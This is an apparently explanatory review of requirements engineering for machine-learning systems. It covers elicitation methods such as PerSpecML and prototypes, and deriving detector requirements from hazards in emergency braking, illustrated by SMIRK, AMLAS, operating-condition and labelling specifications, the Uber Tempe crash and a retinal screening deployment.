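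| Hardest to test | Resistance, resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability, explainability |
| Easiest to test | Resource utilisation, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility, time behaviour |

Time behaviour and resource utilisation are among the easiest to test, so there is little reason to leave them out of a first round of requirements. Opinion was most divided on the responsible AI attributes, which also had the most ratings of "not important". But a low average rating is a poor reason to skip a question. Portability was rated near the bottom, yet the Brazilian team had a portability problem when it had to move its model from graphics processors to ordinary ones.

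All 22 participants agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing helps find more problems earlier. They may be right, but the survey measured only their opinions. With so few invited participants, the rankings could easily change in a larger sample.

### PerSpecML

PerSpecML, a method developed by Villamizar and colleagues, covers business goals and data as well as qualities. It lists 59 "concerns", or matters that a specification may have to settle, and links them to 28 common tasks. A facilitator takes the group through five perspectives in order: system objectives (10 concerns), user experience (9), infrastructure (10), the model (14) and data (16). For each concern, the group decides whether it applies, answers a question on a template and marks the concern as desirable, important or essential. The template flags concerns that may need experiments to settle,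 such as the choice of algorithm. A diagram shows how concerns affect one another. For example, users' need to know the reasons for a prediction may rule out some of the more accurate algorithms. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) describes a later version with 60 concerns.

Villamizar and colleagues tried the method in three rounds and revised it after each. In the first, 68 people on two courses used an early version to specify a model that sorts bank customers into good and bad payers. In the second, six practitioners reviewed specifications for two systems already running in oil refineries. In the third, 14 employees of a Brazilian online retailer, 11 of them novices, specified two real systems from scratch. Thirteen of the 14 strongly agreed that the method was useful, and ten said they would use it again.

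The most concrete benefit was in the refinery round. One specification defined how strongly the system should push users to follow its output, a question that came up in the real project only during late validation. But the researchers wrote that specification after the project had ended, with help from its product owner, who presumably knew by then that the question mattered.

It is also hard to spot gaps in a checklist just by reading it. In the first round, only six of the 68 participants thought anything was missing, but after the last round the researchers added five more concerns, including the cost of running the infrastructure and the decline in a model's performance over time.

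*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo et al., 2026) describes how a ten-person team used PerSpecML in a six-month project on online fraud. One data scientist said the user experience perspective showed that response time was as important as accuracy, which narrowed the options from the start. Several team members found the method long. Others warned that without an experienced facilitator it could turn into an unfocused workshop lasting several days, or leave a "dead document" that nobody opens again. The paper's first author facilitated the workshop in this project, so other teams may find the method harder to use.

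### Showing people what a model produces

Interviews will miss some criteria because the stakeholders have not thought of them yet. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) recommends prototypes for requirements that people cannot express themselves, and a prototype does not have to contain a model. In a wizard-of-Oz experiment, a person does the model's job behind the scenes, for instance by watching a test wearer on live video and sending messages to the watch. The person can also deliberately raise false alarms at different rates to find out when wearers start to ignore the watch or take it off.

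Romao and colleagues describe a prototype that takes even less work to build, a "demo API" that returns made-up outputs in the agreed format. Their software engineers could build against it while the data scientists were still experimenting. In the Brazilian project, a demo API would probably have exposed the mismatch between three categories and one before anyone trained a model.

Reading real cases and outputs can help people identify criteria about content. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes people using a tool that scores texts with a language model. One participant, whose criteria included blood loss, noticed while reading individual cases that blood loss is more serious in a child than in an adult, and added age as a criterion. The participant may well have known this already but not thought of it until then. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes the general problem as a catch-22,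 because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

Stakeholders who see a prototype may base their requirements on whatever it happens to do. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, domain experts, lay users and five language models each wrote criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing an output. After seeing the output, all three groups wrote criteria based on its features, and their criteria became more alike. The experts had often written their factual criteria before an output could influence them. People also reacted to errors and gaps in the outputs, but the language models did not, so a team that has a language model write the criteria risks turning the output's mistakes into requirements.

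Something similar may have happened in Brazil, where Ferreira and colleagues heard that a ministry's approval of one prototype's themes had turned them into the minimum for the team's own models. Their advice is to agree early on a review in which domain experts judge a sample of outputs against an explicit acceptance threshold. With some precautions against anchoring, such a review could go as follows:

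1. Before seeing any output, each expert writes down what a good one must contain and what would make it unacceptable.
2. The experts separately judge a sample of ordinary and difficult cases. The sample mixes outputs from at least two sources, such as two models or a model and a person, without labels to show which is which.
3. For every output they reject, they write one sentence explaining why. They also note anything that should have been there and was not.
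4. The group discusses the disagreements, turns the reasons into criteria and corrects the labelling guide where the experts had understood a label differently.
5. The person who can accept the product sets the share of outputs that must pass, and the experts then apply the criteria to outputs that none of them has seen.

No study has tested this exact sequence. The first two steps are meant to keep one system's habits from becoming the standard. Working separately also stops the experts from copying one another, but it doesn't stop them from sticking to their own earlier judgments. A participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* admitted giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

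### Choosing between methods

There is very little evidence that people find more requirements with one of these methods than with another. The studies of PerSpecML recorded users' opinions of it and had no control group. Two experienced practitioners at the online retailer preferred it to the ML canvas, a simpler template they had used before, but nobody specified the same system with both to see what each missed. The comparison of experts, lay users and language models covers who writes which criteria, not how interviews compare with checklists or prototypes. Romao and colleagues describe empirical evidence in this field as scarce.

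In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) came closer to a direct comparison. They built a chatbot that interviews stakeholders and tested it in 33 simulated interviews. The chatbot made about as many interviewing errors as human interviewers and drew out a large portion of the requirements. Newer language models would probably do better. In a simulation, however, researchers can decide the requirements in advance and then count how many the interviewer missed. A real stakeholder may not yet have decided what error rate is acceptable, in which case the interviewer can't learn it just by asking the right question.

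A more convincing study would have two teams elicit requirements for the same product by different methods, then count how many of the problems found in use each team had foreseen. Such a study would be slow and expensive, which may be why it is hard to find one. According to *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), analysts usually combine techniques and choose them by the phase of the project, the type of requirement, their own experience, and the time and money available. While the evidence is this thin, it is reasonable to choose by the time and money a technique requires. Asking what hardware will run the model takes almost no effort, so every project should do it. A wizard-of-Oz experiment takes far more work and is worth it mainly for products like the watch, which fail if people lose patience with their mistakes.

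## Deriving the component's requirements from the system's goals and hazards

People who know a product can usually describe the harm they want to avoid, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, but they can rarely say how often a model may be wrong before that harm becomes too likely. To work this out, safety engineers start from a hazard, a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as a car that keeps going when someone is in its path.

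According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), developers of products with learned components rarely look for hazards in advance, although two established methods exist. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of the system could fail and what would happen next. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm and examine each command that one part of the system gives another. A command can be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short. With an automatic brake, the car might not brake for a pedestrian, brake for nothing, brake too late or release the brake too soon, and a miss rate measures only the first of these failures.

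### An emergency-braking example

The table below uses illustrative figures to trace one hazard to a requirement on the model. An "approach" is an occasion when the car is heading for a pedestrian and the driver has not braked.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| System goal | The car does not hit pedestrians whom the driver has overlooked |
| Hazard | The car is heading for a pedestrian and does not brake in time |
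| The model's part | It reports pedestrians in camera images, and a controller brakes when it does |
| Error that matters | No report until it is too late to stop |
| Tolerable rate | 1% of approaches may end in a collision; faults in the brakes and controller use up 0.2 points, which leaves 0.8% |
| Requirement | The component reports the pedestrian in time in at least 99.2% of approaches |
| Assumptions | Dry road, speed of at most 50 km/h, pedestrian visible from 40 m |

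The words "in time" need a number. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 m

to stop. If the pedestrian becomes visible at 40 m, the car can travel another 19 m before it is too late, which takes 1.4 seconds. A camera that takes 10 frames a second supplies about 13 frames in that time, so the component has to report the pedestrian within 13 frames.

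This number depends heavily on the assumptions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 m to stop and the component gets 6 frames. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h even with a perfect detector.

The 1% is the hardest figure to justify. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests three sources for such a figure: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. In practice, the requirement may not specify a rate. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) gives "Unwanted emergency braking shall not occur" as a typical safety requirement for automatic brakes. Nobody can show that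 a learned component meets this requirement, so the engineers have to go back and ask what rate would be acceptable.

### Why a rate per frame is not enough

Developers often test a detector on single images. Suppose it misses a visible pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 13 frames is 0.2¹³, or less than one in a billion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, the chance is still 20%.

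Real detectors will be somewhere in between. One might never detect wheelchair users, who make up 1% of pedestrians, and miss everyone else at random in about 19% of frames. Its miss rate per frame would also be 20%, but it would fail in 1% of approaches, which is over the limit of 0.8%. Nearly everyone it failed to protect would be a wheelchair user. A rate per frame cannot distinguish between these three detectors, so the requirement has to cover whole sequences.

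Even a low rate of false alarms per frame can cause frequent needless braking. The camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so at a rate of 0.01% per frame, a car that brakes on every false alarm would brake needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If the manufacturer can accept one needless stop in 10,000 hours, that rate is 36,000 times too high.

The controller could wait for three detections among the 13 frames before it brakes. If errors in different frames were independent, the car would then brake needlessly about once in 400,000 hours and miss about one pedestrian in a million. But a life-size poster at a bus stop would probably cause false alarms in frame after frame, so waiting for three detections would not help.

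Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a detector is right 80% of the time and the system uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. They write that this compensates for errors on single images. With five frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they were fully correlated.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

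Most classifiers output a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The standard rule for choosing it comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

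p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a credit example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, refusing a good applicant costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs 5. The lender should therefore refuse applicants whose chance of being bad is above a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. A comment in the example wrongly gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the two costs. With that threshold, the lender would accept an applicant with an 18% chance of being bad, although accepting has an expected cost of 0.18 × 5 = 0.90 and refusing has an expected cost of 0.82 × 1 = 0.82.

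The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 17% of the applicants who score 0.17 are bad. Under the same rule, a default threshold of 0.5 implies that both errors are equally harmful.

The same costs can show whether a model is worth using at all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are bad, so accepting everyone costs 100 × 5 = 500. A model that catches 70 of them and rejects 90 good applicants costs 30 × 5 + 90 = 240. A model that catches 90 but rejects 450 good applicants costs 10 × 5 + 450 = 500, the same as accepting everyone, despite its higher recall.

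The rule is harder to apply to the brake. If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the car would brake even when there is almost certainly nobody there. The calculation treats every needless stop as equally bad, but after a few of them many drivers would switch the system off, and it would then protect nobody. For hazards, it therefore seems better to set separate limits on misses and false alarms, and to use expected cost only to choose among the thresholds that satisfy both.

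### Comparing the model with people

Berry bases the tolerable rate on how well the people who do the task now perform it. Several experts classify the same representative set of inputs, and their average scores become the "humanly achievable" recall and precision. For stop signs, Berry guesses that both are about 99% and says somebody needs to test this. A model in a self-driving car would have to match both figures.

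Berry would accept lower precision from a model that only collects training images if recall after people check its output is higher than human recall, and if the check takes less time than doing the whole task by hand. *Time line of Validation of an AI, A, for task, T*, a one-page outline of the procedure, adds that the team should keep monitoring the model in use because it may change the task and therefore the requirements.

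Berry argues that people also cause accidents when they do the task, so society can accept a machine that causes no more accidents than they do. Otherwise, a life-critical task is better left to people. A threshold based on this comparison has a justification that outsiders can check, unlike a round number such as 95%.

But a model and a human driver can score equally on images and still have different numbers of accidents. A driver who overlooks a stop sign at first glance may well notice it a moment later, whereas a model may miss the same sign in every frame. To compare them fairly, the team would have to test both on the whole approach to a sign.

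An emergency brake also assists the driver rather than replacing them. For tools that help people with a task, Berry's *Empirical evaluation of tools for hairy requirements engineering tasks* recommends comparing a person with the tool to a person without it, in the same context. By that standard, a brake that detects only half of the pedestrians whom drivers overlook could still save many lives, provided that it rarely brakes unnecessarily and does not make drivers less careful.

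### From hazard to model requirement in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The first two stages cover deriving the component's requirements from the system's goals and hazards.

In the first stage, engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet, without mentioning any machine-learning technique or measure. For example, Hawkins and colleagues require the component to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away from it. The engineers can set less demanding requirements if another part of the system, or a person, would catch the component's mistakes. They also have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output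 too readily.

In the second stage, the team turns these into requirements it can measure on the model. In the example, the component must detect anyone in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position. It must do so across the lighting conditions the system will encounter and for any pose the person takes. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends attaching such conditions to each performance figure, so that testers know the conditions under which it must hold.

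Hawkins and colleagues warn that some errors of the same kind are more harmful than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, so an overall accuracy figure can hide the more dangerous errors.

They also suggest checking the derived requirements before relying on them, either by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system whose component meets them and seeing whether the system behaves safely. The simulation directly tests Jackson's entailment, because if the simulated car still hits people, the specification and the assumptions are not enough to achieve the goal.

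The guidance does not show where a figure such as 0.93 comes from, and worked derivations seem to be rare. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that several aviation guidelines give no examples of translating safety objectives into performance requirements for a single component, and that these guidelines do not apply to learned components.

### The SMIRK safety case

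The most complete public example is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator, and published the requirements, data and test results. SMIRK is for country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model, part of a "safety cage", rejects images that do not resemble the training data.

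The system requirement was that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways to violate it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes without cause ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. The team wrote one model requirement for each hazard and then set numerical limits. The table shows four of these limits with the results on the independent test data.

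| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false positives. The safety cage solves that problem but makes misses within 50 m about 18 times as common. The miss rate is still within the 7% limit, so the tradeoff looks acceptable judging only by the second and third rows.

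The requirement in the fourth row allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3% and records a pass. The component with its safety cage fails the requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements.

The same row shows that real errors can be strongly correlated. With the cage, the component missed the pedestrian in about 2% of frames within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did in the tests. One reason may be that the cage is designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it.

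The misses were also concentrated on one of the three figures in the test images, which showed a woman, a child and a male construction worker in roughly equal numbers. According to the published counts, the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. That is about 8% of the images of him at that distance, which is over the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on the road, so the limit should have applied to each group separately.

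The false positives counted in the test did not quite match the hazard of unnecessary braking, because the team also counted a detection as false if the box around a real pedestrian fitted badly. Most of the false positives that remained with the cage were detections of distant children, for whom braking would have been right.

The team calculated few of the limits from the hazards. It took the 93% from the AMLAS example and checked that SMIRK could achieve it, and it adapted other limits from earlier research. The 4-second limit also came from an earlier system, but the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. As a result, although an evaluator can trace each requirement to a hazard, they cannot tell from the safety case how many more people would be hurt if the 7% limit were 10%.

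Finally, the team ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at that speed needs 26 m to stop. SMIRK still met its system requirement, which was only to start braking.

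### Using failures to revise the requirements

Some of these problems are hard to foresee on paper, so Bennaceur and colleagues built their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail), around failures found in testing. The team describes the possible driving scenarios in a formal grammar. A program then generates scenarios from the grammar and searches for ones in which the simulated car violates a requirement. The team sets aside failures that fall outside the intended use and groups the rest by obstacle, meaning the condition that prevented the goal, such as "pedestrian too small". It then decides whether to change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirements.

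In their example, an emergency brake consistently failed to detect children. They tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Further training on 50 of the failures | Almost no improvement |
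| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer processing time, which was 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

Some of the improvement from the further training may come from the detector learning what simulated children look like. The original detector had learned from ordinary photographs, and the additional examples came from the same simulator as the tests.

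Gentle braking leaves the model unchanged. It replaces one threshold with a range, so a doubtful detection has a milder consequence. The 8% collision rate comes from 2 collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues do not report how often gentle braking slowed the car unnecessarily, which a manufacturer would need to know before choosing this repair.

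They also revised the requirements in response to the failures, adding limits on visibility, figures for response time and confidence, and a statement of how strongly the car should brake when the detector's confidence is low. No actual stakeholders took part, so the study does not show whether drivers or regulators would accept the revised version. The study also did not compare the framework with another approach.

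### When no model can meet the requirement

Suppose the best available detector fails to report 3% of pedestrians in time, but the limit is 0.8%. More training may help, but the limit came from the design of the whole system, so the team can also change that design.

One option is to add a second sensor. If a thermal camera misses 10% of pedestrians, independently of the first camera, and the car brakes when either reports someone, the two together miss only 0.3%. However, the car then brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall but misses rise to 12.7%. These figures don't hold in conditions that affect both sensors, because their misses are then no longer independent.

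Combining models works in a similar way. Berry describes a start-up whose medical models each had high precision but found at most half of the cases. The models found largely different cases, so Berry recommended running them all and pooling the results. Two models that each find half of the cases together find 75% if their errors are independent, and more if they tend to find different ones.

The team can also add a safeguard outside the model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for identifying and implementing the safeguards that each hazard needs. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write that a monitor can watch the model's inputs, surroundings, internal state and outputs. A safeguard also makes errors, as SMIRK's safety cage did, so it needs its own requirements, and the team has to test it together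 with the model.

A person can be the safeguard only if they have enough time and attention to notice the component's mistake. A radiologist reviewing one patient's scan may have both, but a driver with about a second to overrule an emergency brake has neither.

Another way is to restrict the car's use. At 30 km/h the car needs only 9 m to stop, so the component gets 37 frames instead of 13. The car could even stop for the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, if the detector responds within 7 frames. But the extra frames do little for pedestrians the model never detects. A restriction also works only if something enforces it. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark, which adds the assumption that the driver is ready to take over.

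The team could also give the detector's output a less drastic effect. A detector that raises too many false alarms to control the brakes might be acceptable if it only sounds a warning, since a needless beep is much less dangerous than a needless stop. The team would then have to derive the requirements again, because a driver takes longer to react to a warning than a controller takes to brake.

Lastly, whoever set the 1% limit on collisions may decide to raise it. The record should then show that the limit changed and why. If nobody will accept the higher risk, Berry's advice to leave life-critical tasks to people applies.

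## Specifying the operating conditions and the data

The braking example requires a timely report in at least 99.2% of approaches, but this limit can't be tested until somebody states which approaches it covers. Suppose a detector reports 99.5% of pedestrians in time by day and 97% at night. If 10% of approaches happen at night, it succeeds in 99.25% overall and meets the limit. In a taxi fleet where 30% of approaches happen at night, the same detector succeeds in 98.75%, which is below the limit.

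Heyn and colleagues (2021) describe a sensor that uses a learned model to detect electric arcs in a switchboard. The characteristics of an arc depend on the equipment connected to the board. If a customer installs an identical sensor in a board with different loads, or the components age, nobody can guarantee that the sensor will still work well enough. The developers fixed the context in which the sensor will perform when they chose the training and test data, whether or not they wrote that context down.

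### Listing and bounding the conditions

In driving and aviation, the operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of that context, which sets out the conditions in which the makers designed and tested the system to perform safely. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts the attributes of a driving ODD into scenery (such as road and junction types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed).

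Each attribute needs a measurable bound, such as "at least 10 lux at the road surface" rather than "good light". The list also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. For example, if fog is not mentioned and the rule allows everything the list does not exclude, the component has to work in fog. If the rule allows only listed conditions, the car must not rely on the component in fog.

Here is a short example for the pedestrian detector, with illustrative figures:

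| Attribute | Bound | Data requirement | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets, no motorways | Sequences from every district, at and away from crossings | Position on the map |
| Own speed | At most 50 km/h | Sequences from 10 to 50 km/h | Speedometer |
| Light | At least 10 lux at the road surface | At least 30% of sequences after dark | Light sensor |
| Weather | Dry road, no fog | Dry roads, plus some rain and fog to test the check | Rain sensor, visibility sensor |
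| People | Anyone on or near the road, whatever they are doing | Minimum numbers of children, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles and people partly hidden | None |
| Camera | Production model, behind a clean windscreen | All test images from this camera | Test for dirt |

An ODD normally describes the car's surroundings but not its camera. A detector trained on images from one lens may do worse with another, so the component's own operating conditions should include the camera.

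### From conditions to data requirements

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) adapts the negotiation card to data labelling. Developers and the company that labels their images complete the new card before labelling starts. In the worked example, an emergency brake for dense city centres, at least 10% of the road users in the dataset must be wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children, and at least 5% must be more than half hidden. Labellers deliver 1,000 images a week, and the developers can reject a batch unless the labels cover more than 99% of the road users. Camera images and laser-scanner readings need timestamps and calibration files so that they can be aligned.

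Percentage quotas need a stated total, because 5% of 200 road users is only ten children. They also don't control combinations of attributes, so a dataset could meet all of these quotas without containing any wheelchair users after dark. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations, which is too many for any team to collect, but only 405 pairs of values. A team could therefore require a minimum number of examples of each pair and add the larger combinations that the hazard analysis shows to be dangerous.

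Adding extra rare cases to a dataset makes them more common there than on the street, which can change whether a detector meets an overall requirement. Suppose a detector reports 90% of wheelchair users in time and 99.5% of everyone else. In a test set where 10% of people use wheelchairs, it scores 98.6% overall and fails to reach the required 99.2%. On streets where 1% of people use wheelchairs, it would score 99.4% and pass. The requirement should therefore state what share of each group to assume when calculating any overall score, as well as set a minimum score for each group, which SMIRK lacked.

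The card also requires someone to blur all faces before the labellers see the images. This protects privacy, but if the developers train the model on the blurred images, it will not process a clear face until it is in use. The data requirement should specify whether the developers train on the blurred or the original images.

Deciding how much variety is enough is harder. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One interviewee suggested sorting camera images by the descriptions in the ODD to show where data are missing. If the model does poorly at night or in snow, the team can then select more images of those conditions. But the interviewees had no agreed measure of variety. Another asked how anyone would know that they had covered "enough variety of children",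 and whether to measure it by the size of the child in the image or by the surroundings.

### What counts as a pedestrian

Collecting enough pedestrians also depends on what the word means. Peng and colleagues define a pedestrian as any live person on foot, and a rider as any person on a small vehicle such as a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard. Their rules for labellers settle some of the cases that these definitions leave open:

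| Case | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Label as a pedestrian | Riders move faster, so the car must brake earlier for them |
| Person in a wheelchair | Label as a rider and add "wheelchair" | Slower than other riders |
| Person partly hidden | Draw the box around the whole estimated body, including the feet | The software that predicts paths needs to know where the feet touch the ground |
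| Reflection in a shop window | Ignore | The car might brake for it |
| Person on foot on a highway or rural road | Flag the image | Outside the operating conditions |

These definitions depend on the rest of the system, so another product might need different ones. Grouping wheelchair users with riders makes sense for predicting speed, but a supplier could then meet a requirement to detect 99% of "pedestrians" without detecting any wheelchair users. The requirement in the braking example should therefore cover every person, whatever the label.

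A team that writes such a list from memory will probably forget some cases. Peng and colleagues cite research that instead draws on outside knowledge, using ontologies (structured maps of concepts and their relations) or semantic webs to define a concept and evaluate a dataset's diversity. For example, an ontology might link "pedestrian" to postures, clothing, carried objects and mobility aids. If it includes crutches and no image in the dataset shows them, the team has found a gap. Peng and colleagues object that this work concentrates on the finished dataset and overlooks how people label it, including what happens when they disagree. An ontology also can't show which cases matter for braking, so the team still has to work that out from the hazards.

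### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists how the car's software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
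|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It might have predicted a crossing if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB explained that this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

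The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's limits on automatic braking. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. It then suppressed braking for one more second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms.

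Uber's written operating conditions allowed tests at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways, in heavy rain or in snow, and set no limit on light. The software would start only on a mapped route, while the operator was responsible for judging the weather. Under US federal policy at the time, an ODD was supposed to include speeds, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's limits covered all four, and the car was within them when it crashed. None of the limits concerned how pedestrians behave, although the design in effect relied on the environment assumption that people cross at crosswalks.

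The missing requirement was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, but this estimate concerns a case the engineers already knew about.

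### Ungradable images in Thai clinics

Google's model screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The model was trained on high-quality scans, so its developers foresaw a problem with poor images and made the system reject those below a certain quality. Poor images still caused trouble in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics there that used the system.

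The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the study, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and resented referrals for eyes that looked healthy to them. The system also had to upload each image over the internet, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

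An accuracy figure for a model like this normally covers only the images it accepts. Suppose the model detects 90% of cases among those images but rejects 20% of all images, at the same rate for diseased and healthy eyes. It then detects only 72% of cases at the first visit. The others may still be found, but only if the patients make the second trip. A requirement based on what the clinics needed would set a minimum share of patients who get a result the same day, from photographs that nurses take with the clinic's own camera in its usual room.

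The developers could meet such a requirement by training on lower-quality photographs, or the clinics could improve their lighting. Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the system and its surroundings. Taking photographs in the clinics for a few days beforehand would probably have revealed the problem.

### What automotive engineers say about data and labels

In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) used the same group interviews to ask why engineers find data and labels hard to specify. Some engineers had worried about bounding boxes that were a couple of pixels out, but found that inconsistent labels were a bigger problem. Hundreds of labellers had interpreted the specification differently, so the same type of object could be labelled as one class in one image and another in the next. Lane changes caused similar confusion because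 the rules did not specify which lane the car was in halfway through.

The researchers recommend concentrating on consistency instead of pixel precision. They report that workshop participants ranked consistency as the most pressing challenge with labels, but it received only about five of 31 votes, one more than each of the next three topics. The lack of any votes for pixel precision supports the recommendation better.

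Several interviewees wanted a numerical requirement for label quality but could not derive one. An engineer can estimate the accuracy a function needs, but the effect of lower-quality labels on that accuracy depends on the model and often becomes clear only after training. Some customers asked for a precision that was impossible with the data they supplied. Labellers also did not know whether to guess or to mark an object as unclear. This is easy to fix by adding an "unclear" label to the labelling guide, with instructions for when to use it.

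The operating conditions also changed during development. A safety engineer described how the team finds events that trigger unsafe behaviour, restricts the function and repeats this until the remaining events are acceptable. Heyn and colleagues conclude that a data specification can only be created iteratively. This seems right, but iteration also allows a team to remove difficult conditions until the model passes. The team should therefore record each restriction and its reason, and check that the restricted product is still useful.

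More recent interviews describe much the same problems. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, held between September 2024 and February 2025. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One team's rules did not make clear whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. Another interviewee said that guidelines cannot be both concise and complete. When the rules changed, teams had to send finished batches back for correction.

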